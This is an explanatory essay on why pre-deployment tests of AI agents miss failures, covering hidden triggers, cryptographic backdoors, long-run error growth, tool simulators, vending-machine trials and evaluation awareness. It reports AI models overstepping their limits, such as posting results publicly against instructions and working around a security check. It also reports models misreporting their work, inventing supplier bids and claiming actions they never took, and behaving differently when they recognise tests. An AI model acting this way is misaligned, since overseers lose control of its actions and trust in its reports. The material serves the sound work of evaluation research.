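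Williams and colleagues propose a related improvement to deployment simulation, which would oversample the kinds of conversation most likely to go wrong and then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. If every case of the one-in-10-million catastrophe fell within an identifiable 0.1% of conversations, the rate within that group would be one in 10,000. About 30,000 runs from the group would then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with 30 million runs under ordinary sampling. But the developer must know which conversations belong to the group, and reweighting can't account for new abilities that old conversations don't elicit.

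### Hidden triggers

A trigger is a feature of the input that causes a model to fail in a way it otherwise does not. Testers cannot predict this failure by extrapolating from prompts without the trigger, because the model's behavior on those prompts gives no hint of it.

Srivastava, in a single-author preprint, calculates how badly a trigger can mislead a tester. The calculation compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of deployment inputs that do, and L how much higher the unsafe model's average loss is with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs m random tests to estimate the model's average loss in deployment.

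With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests contains the trigger. The two models then give the tester the same evidence, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. Their true losses differ by at least δL, which means that the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof takes a different route and arrives at a slightly weaker result. For at least one of the two models, the average error is at least

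(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input per million and in 20% of deployment inputs, and the unsafe model always fails when it appears and never otherwise. Then ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. With 100,000 tests, the bound is

(0.2/4)(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.05 × 0.905 ≈ 0.045

The average error is at least 4.5 percentage points, no matter how the tester turns the results into an estimate. A tester who reports the observed failure rate would do much worse with the unsafe model, reporting zero about 90% of the time even though the model fails in a fifth of real sessions.

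The result depends on the trigger being much more common in deployment than in the test. If δ were also one in a million, the bound would fall to about 0.0000002. A representative sample of real use therefore removes most of the problem, which is a strong argument for deployment simulation.

This can happen without anyone planting a trigger. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The coding agent's time-outs are the extreme case, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, so (1 − ε)ᵐ is 1 for any number of tests. A model that recognised tests could use the absence of test-like features as its trigger.

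Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, choosing each new input based on the system's earlier answers doesn't help a tester find a trigger. If the triggers are scattered among the inputs as if at random, m tests find one with probability at most mε, or 10% in the example above. But a trigger that consists of a phrase or a topic has structure that a search might exploit.

### Undetectable backdoors

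A backdoor is a deliberately planted trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can add one that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Their method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model misbehaves only when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To find an input on which the altered and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

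In some simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors that nobody could feasibly detect, even with the full weights and training data. So analysing a model's internals is not guaranteed to find the failures that testing misses.

Srivastava adapts the idea to triggers that someone creates after release. Someone with secret information can put the trigger into every deployment input, while a tester without that information has almost no chance of producing one. The proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs and cannot compute the function that defines the trigger. Like the 2022 result, it also relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

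The main reply is that these models are designed to defeat testers, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. There is no obvious reason why training a model to write code would teach it to check digital signatures. Probes also easily detected the triggers that Anthropic planted in its own models, although those models were not built to evade probes.

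This reply is fairly convincing for a company that trains its own model and trusts its staff and data, but weaker for one that builds a product on weights from a stranger, who could have deliberately chosen the worst case. It also provides little reassurance about accidental triggers, which tests can miss even without any cryptography if the test inputs rarely or never contain them.

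## Long runs and how small differences grow

An agent that makes 300 tool calls in a session has 300 chances to meet a condition that its tests left out. The coding agent met a time-out in about a tenth of its real sessions. Suppose each tool call has a 0.1% chance of timing out, independently of the others. The chance of at least one time-out is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, in a session of 100 calls and about 63% in a session of 1,000.

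If the agent still deletes files in one in 20 sessions with a time-out and one in 1,000 without, it will fail in about 3.2% of the longer sessions. In a test where the tools never time out, the failure rate would still be 0.1%. The tools are as reliable as before, but the real failure rate is now 32 times the test rate instead of six times.

### The chance that a simulated run still matches

Imagine running the agent twice on the same request, with the same weights and the same random draws, once with real tools and once with simulated ones. The two runs stay together until a simulated reply differs from the real one. Let e be the chance of this at each call, given that the runs have matched so far. The chance that they still match after T calls is

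(1 − e)^T

| Mismatch per call | After 10 calls | After 100 | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a simulator gets 99 in 100 replies right, only one in 20 of its runs would still match a real one after 300 calls. To keep 95% of runs matching for that long, it could get only about one reply in 5,800 wrong.

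Almost any two replies differ somewhere, if only in a time stamp, so e should count only differences that change what the agent does next. When real replies vary by chance, e is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated replies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. We can always pair the random draws so that the real and simulated replies differ with probability exactly e.

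### Bounds on the error in a forecast

Two runs that match throughout either both contain a failure or both lack one. The failure probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance of a mismatch somewhere in the run. That chance is at most the sum of the chances at each call, so

|R_dep − R_test| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ eT

This assumes that the simulated tools are the only difference between test and deployment.

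The bound is of little use for rare failures unless e is tiny. Suppose the simulator errs in one of every 10,000 replies and a session has 100 calls, so eT is 1%. If the agent deletes files in 0.1% of simulated sessions, the real rate could be anything from zero to 1.1%. To guarantee that the real rate is no more than twice the simulated one, the developer would need a simulator that errs at most once in 100,000 replies.

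Some harms add up over a session instead of happening once. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, such as the share of a minute that the agent wastes. A first mismatch at step t can change the cost of that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps in all. It happens at that step with probability at most e. The total expected cost can therefore differ by at most

e[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

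With e at 0.1%, this is about 5 for a run of 100 steps and 20 for a run of 200. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error, because a longer run has more steps where something can go wrong and more steps afterward that the mistake can affect.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version of this result, now called the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They studied a program that learns an approximate model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. If the model is accurate enough at each step, any plan will earn nearly the same average reward in the model as in reality, but longer runs require a more accurate model.

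Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found the same growth in a different problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Here the environment is real, but the decision-maker is a program trained to imitate an expert. If the program errs with probability e in the situations the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as about eT². One error can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, for which it has no training examples. For example, a driving program trained only on a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane was never shown how to get back from the edge.

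Deployment simulation would have a similar weakness if it ran for more than one turn, because each new reply from the candidate model could take the conversation further from any recorded one.

### When the errors stay small

These bounds describe the worst case, in which one wrong reply can spoil everything after it, but agents can often correct the effects. If the coding agent lists a folder's contents again before deleting anything, an earlier mistake in the list does no harm. When each mismatch affects at most k steps, the expected difference in cost is at most ekT, which grows in proportion to the run's length, T. For a run of 100 steps with e at 1% and k at 3, the limit is 3, compared with about 50 if a mismatch can affect every remaining step.

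Errors in individual runs can also cancel out when computing a failure rate. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of runs, 40 pairs have a failure only with simulated tools and another 40 only with real ones. The failure rates are equal even though 80 pairs disagree. The simulator is then a good enough statistical copy, even if each session is computationally irreducible. But errors that all shift the rate in the same direction, such as those caused by leaving out time-outs, do not cancel out.

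Mismatches may also cluster in a few kinds of session. Suppose half of all sessions use tools that the simulator copies perfectly, and half use tools that it gets wrong 2% of the time. The average error rate is still 1%, but just over half of the sessions match after 300 calls, rather than the 5% expected if every call were equally risky. That 5% estimate would greatly understate the simulator's accuracy for the first half of sessions and slightly overstate it for the second.

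Models' own failures cluster in this way. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step of every task had carried the same independent risk of failure, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates.

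The pessimistic bounds fit better when a step is hard to undo. An agent cannot unsend an email or recover a file after deleting the only copy. It may also save a false statement in its notes, read it a week later and treat it as fact.

### Feedback, fading instructions and the calendar

In a long session, an agent helps create its own inputs. A coding agent that renames a file on Monday will have to work with the new name on Thursday. The agent's work also affects how closely people check it. An engineer may start checking every change after finding two bad edits, or stop checking after finding none. So the mix of conditions in deployment, D_dep, depends partly on the model, and no developer can record it fully before the model is in use.

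Instructions can also lose their effect as a session gets longer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When it trained a model to remember them, the model behaved as intended for longer. A one-hour test can therefore measure how well an agent obeys a rule it has just read, but not whether it will still obey that rule on the third day.

Running out of space for text is probably not the only reason long runs fail. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Each model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens and had to save anything older in notes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when this window filled up and when a run went wrong.

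Time is another obstacle. A company can run a thousand sessions at once, but it cannot shorten a session in which the agent has to wait for other people. If a supplier takes three days to answer, a realistic test takes at least three days. Backlund and Petersson avoided the wait by having each tool call move a simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. Most of their runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. To save that time, they had to replace every supplier and customer with software, so they could not observe how real ones would behave.

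### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its pre-deployment tests had missed unwanted behaviour that came largely from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of the restricted environment they ran in, whereas this model often kept trying.

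In one case, during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, the model posted its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed posting only to an internal channel. The model took about an hour to get past the restrictions, so a half-hour evaluation would have recorded no breach. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and worked around a security check that blocked it.

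OpenAI points out that every step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. This is a problem for any test that judges one action at a time. The main deployment-simulation experiment graded only the last reply, which works for a false statement but would often miss a violation spread over many steps.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, aiming to match the mix and length of real trajectories. It says the model also behaved more safely in use as a result of improving on these tests, but gives no figures. It then checked its new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. When it wrote the account, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion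 of the safeguards.

These replays show that long runs are hard to reproduce. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action each time, because of chance and because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well in a replay, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the run may have diverged from the original before the point where the problem occurred.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing access but objects that its new tests partly match failures it has already seen. He sees no explanation of how the company will catch behaviour it doesn't anticipate. He also doubts that forgetting was the central problem, since the model seemed to put its goal ahead of its instructions. If he is right, better memory for instructions will help less than OpenAI's account implies.

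The objection is strong against treating the rebuilt tests as complete, but OpenAI doesn't treat them that way. It says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it relies on limited, monitored release to find what the tests miss. The tests can still show whether the failures they cover are becoming rarer. However, OpenAI learned which failures to test for only after staff had used the model on real work.

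### How long existing tests are

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success to the time the experts took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By its count, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

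Sixteen hours is two working days of human time. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so even METR's longest tasks may not take an agent the days or weeks that OpenAI describes. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Each has a clear goal and a result that software can score, and little depends on other people.

METR can't make a longer test by joining short tasks. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because an agent could do them in any order and a mistake in one would not affect the others. In the long tasks it wants, such as debugging a complex system, each repair exposes a new problem and errors can accumulate.

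With so few long tasks, the results depend increasingly on how METR fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one fitting mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated" and said longer ones were necessary. There is little sign yet of a replacement set. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the latest update logged on METR's horizon page as of 6 October 2026 was from 8 May.

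A 50% success rate is also far below the reliability that a safety case requires. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and the result would be much more sensitive to faulty tasks. Even a 99% horizon would only measure whether agents finish their tasks, and an agent can do something harmful while finishing a task.

### A simulated business and a real one

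Longer tests exist outside METR's collection. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson designed at their company Andon Labs, an agent repeatedly performs simple jobs such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The agent starts with $500. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails using facts about real wholesalers, and a formula calculates how many items customers buy at each price. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end.

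Each model made five runs, and one person without experience of the task made a single run for comparison:

| Who ran the business | Average final worth | Worst final worth | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's result, but only three of its five runs made money. In its shortest run, the model acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine, and then misread the rule about when the business would fail. It wrote emails announcing that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson report that models rarely recovered from such breakdowns. This is close to the worst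 case behind the T² bound, where an early mistake affects every later step.

Five runs is also a very small sample. Even if all five had gone well, the system could still plausibly break down in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. Long tests are expensive, so developers tend to do fewer runs as they make the tests more realistic.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

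The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount was unwise because nearly all of its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, which a short test that ended with the announcement would have missed.

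Vending-Bench had shown that simulated agents could break down in strange ways during long runs, and Claudius later broke down too. Around 1 April 2025, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing an explanation involving April Fools' Day, whereas agents in the simulation usually didn't recover. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or why it ended.

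But the simulation left out an important cause of the losses. Its customers were a formula, so they could respond to a price by buying less but not by arguing. Simulating ten years of business instead of months would not have produced any haggling. The comparison has limits, since Claudius used a newer model and different tools, and its customers tried unusually hard to make it misbehave.

The second phase went better. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's December 2025 report on it, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, added tools for tracking customers and costs, and required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It had also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of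 refunds, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night.

It is hard to say which change helped most, because Anthropic made many at once and the staff who bought from Claudius had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. The agents still needed a lot of human help, including rescue from bad agreements with customers. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run their own test. Their machine went bankrupt after they manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that copes with customers who have lost interest in tricking it may not cope with new customers.

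Andon Labs used what it learned from real shops to make its simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In early 2026, Futurism reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, but it calculated that figure rather than taking it from a person's run.

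A higher balance does not necessarily mean a safer agent, because the balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another simulated vending business, makes the more general point that final outcomes explain little about why agents succeed or fail. TechRepublic connects the $11,182 with a competitive version of the test, but TechFeed gives that figure for Opus 5 working alone and about $7,000 for a competitive round.

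Real shops have continued to have problems. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a store that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave the agent running it, Luna, $100,000 and two human employees. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that errors in the staff schedule closed the store for several days, and also mentions trouble with memory and consistency. Early losses came to about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. At the time of the September visit that Slashdot relayed, the store had no customers and was still losing money fast.

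The rent of $7,500 a month may be as much to blame for these losses as the agent. Andon Labs also let an agent run a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic about its first two weeks, but two weeks are weak evidence about a business that has to last for years. The San Francisco lease runs for three years, so a test covering all of it in real time would end in 2029, when the model it began with would probably be long out of use.

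## Tools and outside systems that change

A replayed chat needs little more than the recorded text, but a replayed coding session also needs files, servers and websites for the agent to work with. Suppose an engineer asked the coding agent to repair a build in March, and the company replays the session with a new model in June. By then, someone has fixed the build and deleted the branch. When the new model tries to run the tests, the company still needs some way to return a result.

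The dilemma that Williams and colleagues describe is especially hard to avoid in coding sessions, which can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside systems. The exact state of those systems is hard to rebuild, but a model connected to the live systems during a test might leak private data or damage something.

### Five ways to answer a tool call

There are several options between invented replies and live systems. This table runs from the least realistic to the most:

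| Source of the reply | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model invents it | It can answer any call, cheaply and safely | File names, numbers and errors may not match the real system |
| A recording of an earlier reply | Every detail, if the agent repeats the recorded call | New calls, and calls that depend on what the agent has just changed |
| A copy of the files in a container | The effects of the agent's own edits and commands | Outside services, other people, and the speed and memory of the real machine |
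| Live services, read-only | Real data | Calls that change something, and data that has changed since the session |
| Live services, full access | Almost everything | Any harm is real, and runs can interfere with one another |

The order is only approximate, because a recorded reply is perfect when the agent makes the same call in the same situation. But if the agent lists a folder, creates a file and lists the folder again, a recording made before the file existed will leave it out, and the agent may conclude that its command failed.

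A container is a closed-off environment with its own copy of the files and programs. It can actually run the agent's commands, though not necessarily under the same conditions. In a 2026 post on infrastructure noise, Anthropic writes that two coding agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test". While running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the company found that even the way a tester enforces such limits can change what the benchmark measures.

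Even with read-only access, an agent can send private text to an outside company in a search query. Read-only access also returns current data, so in the June replay the agent would see code from March alongside documentation from June, a combination the engineer never faced.

If every run has full access to the same code repository, the first of 1,000 runs might delete a branch that the other 999 need. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) says that frequent calls to real services are slow and expensive, and that building a reliable offline copy usually takes a lot of manual work.

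All five options assume that the tester knows which systems the agent can reach. In 2026, several AI laboratories' test environments turned out to reach real systems, so runs that the testers had counted as tests were partly deployment.

### How a tool simulator works

Williams and colleagues' method builds on ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 to identify the risks of agents without connecting them to real tools. A second language model, the tool simulator, replies to each tool call in place of the real tool.

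*PhGPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to plan their use of tools, describes a basic version in which software sends each tool call to the simulator instead of a real service. The simulator's prompt contains the user's request, the recent calls and replies, the tool's name and description, and the details of the new call. The simulator answers in the style of the tool, perhaps with a status message or a few lines of structured data. The software removes any explanation around the answer and passes the rest to the agent, which continues as if the tool had run.

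With only this information, the simulator has to guess. If the coding agent asks what is in a folder called "reports", the simulator can produce six plausible file names, but they probably won't be the real ones. OpenAI's researchers gave their simulator four aids that reduce the guessing:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. If the call is merely similar, it can adapt the old result.
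- **The code at the matching date.** A container holds the code as it stood during the original session, including files that the engineer had not yet saved to the shared history. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need the network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past calls and replies.** Examples from other sessions show what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
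- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, without being able to change anything.

In the June replay, the new model's request to run the tests would go to the container, which would hold the code from March and any edits the model had just made. If the model called an unusual internal tool, the response might take its format from the database and its content from the original trajectory.

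The original trajectory also records failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues think this may matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. With a trajectory to copy from, the coding agent's substitute tools could have reproduced some of the time-outs they left out. The trajectory helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because it may contain no similar call to copy.

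### The test on OpenAI's coding sessions

Williams and colleagues tried the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. They chose internal coding work partly because models can cause harm inside the company before public release, and partly because its heavy use of tools makes it hard to simulate. They sampled the sessions at random, but only from those for which they had the complete state of the code.

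GPT-5.4 produced the original sessions. The team cut each one off after the last user message and had GPT-5.5 carry out the final turn with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then read the shared beginning and the two endings, which were in random order, and picked the one it judged to be real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated ending, so at 50% the judge does no better than chance.

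The win rate rose from 11.6% without the aids to 49.5% with all four. Each aid the team tested also appeared to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up. This is good evidence that most of the original simulator's obvious faults came from missing information, which a company can often supply from its own records.

This result is weaker evidence that the simulated tools were accurate. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes the simulator tended to make. The team also used agents to improve the simulator's and judge's instructions over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more discerning. Strengthening the judge made the test harder, but a simulator tuned against one judge may still have flaws that another would notice.

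The endings also came from different models. If the judge found GPT-5.5's way of working more natural, this would raise the win rate and could hide faults in the tool replies.

An average near 50% can hide rare errors too. Suppose that 99 in 100 simulated endings were perfect, so the judge chose each of them half the time, and the hundredth was so obviously fake that the judge never chose it. The win rate would be

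0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 0% = 49.5%

which is exactly what the team reported. One bad ending in 100 would make little difference to an estimate of a common behaviour. But many of the failures in OpenAI's ChatGPT experiment occurred fewer than 50 times in 100,000 replies, and a simulator error that occurs 1,000 times in 100,000 could easily distort rates that low.

### Looking real and producing the same behaviour

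A simulated reply can look real and still change what the agent does. For example, a real command might return "permission denied" where the simulator returns "done". Both replies are believable, but only the real one would show whether the agent tries to get around the restriction. By contrast, a time stamp in the wrong format may expose a reply as fake without affecting what the agent does next.

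In a more direct check, OpenAI's researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions with simulated tools, and found that each category of misbehaviour occurred at a rate similar to that in real internal use. This result matters more to a forecast than the win rate does. However, this is probably the easiest case for the simulator, because a model is likely to repeat many of its own calls, and the original trajectory already contains their results.

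*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Anthropic's Petri tool real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. Greater realism may not have mattered for this behaviour, or the remaining signs of a test may have kept the rate from changing.

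Making a test more realistic can also raise or lower the measured rate of a behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made Petri's simulated messages and tool replies more realistic. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The realistic tasks were longer and more detailed, and in them Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not taken, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. The original audits were too short and offered too few tools for this to happen. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps in the original audits in response to blunt orders and unreachable managers, and the realistic versions mostly left out both.

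The same work reports a much less favourable result for simulated coding environments than OpenAI's 49.5%. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, used Petri to simulate the rest, and asked the model under test to compare the result with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single method of improving realism reached a win rate of 20%. But their simulator started from only one message, whereas OpenAI's had the session's whole history and the code. Their judge also compared entire sessions instead of final turns, so it had more chances to find a mistake.

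Starting from a longer piece of a real session seems to help outsiders as well. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut public coding sessions partway through and had a model invent the later user messages and tool replies. When their judge compared sessions with unrelated real ones, it chose the partly invented sessions 42% of the time and the real sessions they came from 43% of the time. It chose sessions that a model had invented from the start only 29% of the time.

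The one-percentage-point gap is less impressive than it seems, because the judge also read the real beginning, and the invented ending lasted at most three exchanges. A longer invented ending has more room for contradictions. Even with these short endings, output from the model Kimi K3 described an invented file identifier as looking like a "fake mocked value".

### How often simulators are wrong

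Comparing a model's predictions with a real tool's results measures accuracy better than a judge's impression does. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), seven language models predicted the results of 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments. For each call, the model received the current data and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. An ordinary program then ran the tool and checked the answers.

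The models were almost always right about the data when a call changed nothing, but when a call changed something, they predicted the new data correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% when they could reason first. In a larger set of 1,300 calls, accuracy fell from between 53% and 81% for calls that changed one item to between 1% and 6% for calls that changed five.

These figures overstate how often a simulator would mislead an agent. Any mistake counted as a complete failure, even a wrong timestamp that no model could have predicted because it depended on the clock. The benchmark also includes many calls that make several changes, and real sessions may contain fewer such calls.

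Still, some of the simulators' errors would matter. One call added three wildlife observations made more than 11 days apart. The real tool accepted them, but one simulator rejected them as duplicates "within 1 minute", and three others flagged valid latitudes as invalid. If unexpected tool errors lead agents to misbehave, false rejections like these could make a test overstate how often agents fail.

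Many wrong predictions about the data came with a correct reply. For four of the models, this was true of 50% to 64% of the errors on calls with at least three changes. For example, the coding agent might move a folder and correctly receive the reply "moved", while the simulator's record still shows the folder in its old place. Several calls later, the agent might find what looks like a leftover copy and delete it. A judge who read only the first reply would miss the error, which could affect the rest of a long session.

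OpenAI's container makes it possible to run a tool's code, which Liu and colleagues did not let the models do. Their results therefore strongly support running commands wherever a tester can and using the language model for the rest. The remaining calls go to systems the tester can't copy, where checks are often looser. According to the grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the simulator can't see the real environment, and the grader should check session-specific details only for valid format and reasonable content. An entirely invented list of files could therefore pass.

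Simulated tools are particularly weak at reproducing error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) gave each simulator the data that the real tool held when it was recorded, then compared the simulator with the recording. The baseline simulator returned generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. An agent may need such a code to decide whether to wait, try again or stop.

Simulated tools work better for judging the coarser question of whether an agent completed its task. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judging success from the agent's sessions recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

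### When the tools change after the test

Even a perfect copy of today's tools can be out of date next month. For example, a supplier might change a delete command so that it erases files permanently instead of moving them to a recycling bin. An agent that often deletes files and restores them later would then lose work, although its behaviour had not changed. A database of old replies would make the simulator less accurate here, because it would lead the simulator to reproduce the recycling bin.

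Web pages change too, sometimes because an attacker has added instructions aimed at agents that read them. Other agents can also change. If the company's agents review one another's code, releasing a new model changes the reviewers as well as the author, so the old model's recorded reviews are out of date from the first day.

New tools create a different problem, because the recorded sessions contain no requests that involve them. Suppose the coding agent ends each session with a report to the engineer, and in 5% of sessions it pastes a full error log into the report. One log in 50 contains a password. A password therefore appears in 0.1% of reports, but the only reader is an engineer who already has it, so nobody counts this as a failure. A month after release, the company adds a connector (a link to an outside service) that lets the agent post its report on a customer's support ticket,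 and the agent does so in a tenth of sessions. If the agent's habits stay the same, customers receive a password in

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of sessions, or 10 in every 100,000.

A replay of a million old sessions would contain no such leak. By the rule of three, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below three in a million. That claim would be correct for the old tools, but the true rate with the connector is about 33 times that limit.

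The company could add a description of the connector to the old sessions and let the simulator answer any calls to it. This would show whether the agent posts reports without being asked. But no engineer in those sessions wanted to update a ticket, so the agent would have little reason to use the connector. The company could write new requests, but it would have to guess how people will use the connector.

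An analyst could find this hazard without running the agent, by asking who will be able to read its reports once the connector exists. The old sessions would still show how often the agent pastes logs and how often those logs contain passwords. They wouldn't show what share of sessions will use the connector, or whether the agent will write differently for customers.

Before anyone knows how the agent behaves with a new tool, the company can at least limit how wrong its forecast could be. Let s be the share of sessions that use the tool, R_old the failure rate in all other sessions and R_new the rate in sessions that use it. Then

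R_dep = (1 − s)R_old + sR_new

R_new could be anything from 0 to 1. With R_old at 0.1% and s at 10%, the overall failure rate could therefore be between 0.09% and about 10.1%. If the company gives the connector to only a few engineers at first, so that s is 0.1%, the upper limit falls to about 0.2%. These limits assume that the connector affects only the sessions that use it. The company would still have to learn R_new from those engineers' real work, much as OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures from a small group of staff.

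## Models that recognise a test

The missing time-outs and the new connector would mislead a tester even if the coding agent did not know whether it was in a test. A tester who learned of them could add them to the test and close that part of the fidelity gap. Some models, however, can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If such a model also behaves differently in the two settings, that difference is another source of error.

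Evaluation awareness can make minor details matter. A tester could normally ignore a time stamp in the wrong format, but it can change the measured failure rate if it reveals the test to an agent that is more careful in tests. The error can also grow while the test stays the same, because a more capable model may notice clues that an earlier one missed. A tool simulator that never times out, by contrast, leaves out the same time-outs for every model.

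### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and carry on as before. A failure rate is distorted only if detection changes what the model does. Write d_test for the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, and d_dep for the share of real sessions that it treats as tests. Let a be its failure rate in sessions it treats as tests and b its rate in all others. Then

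R_test = d_test·a + (1 − d_test)·b

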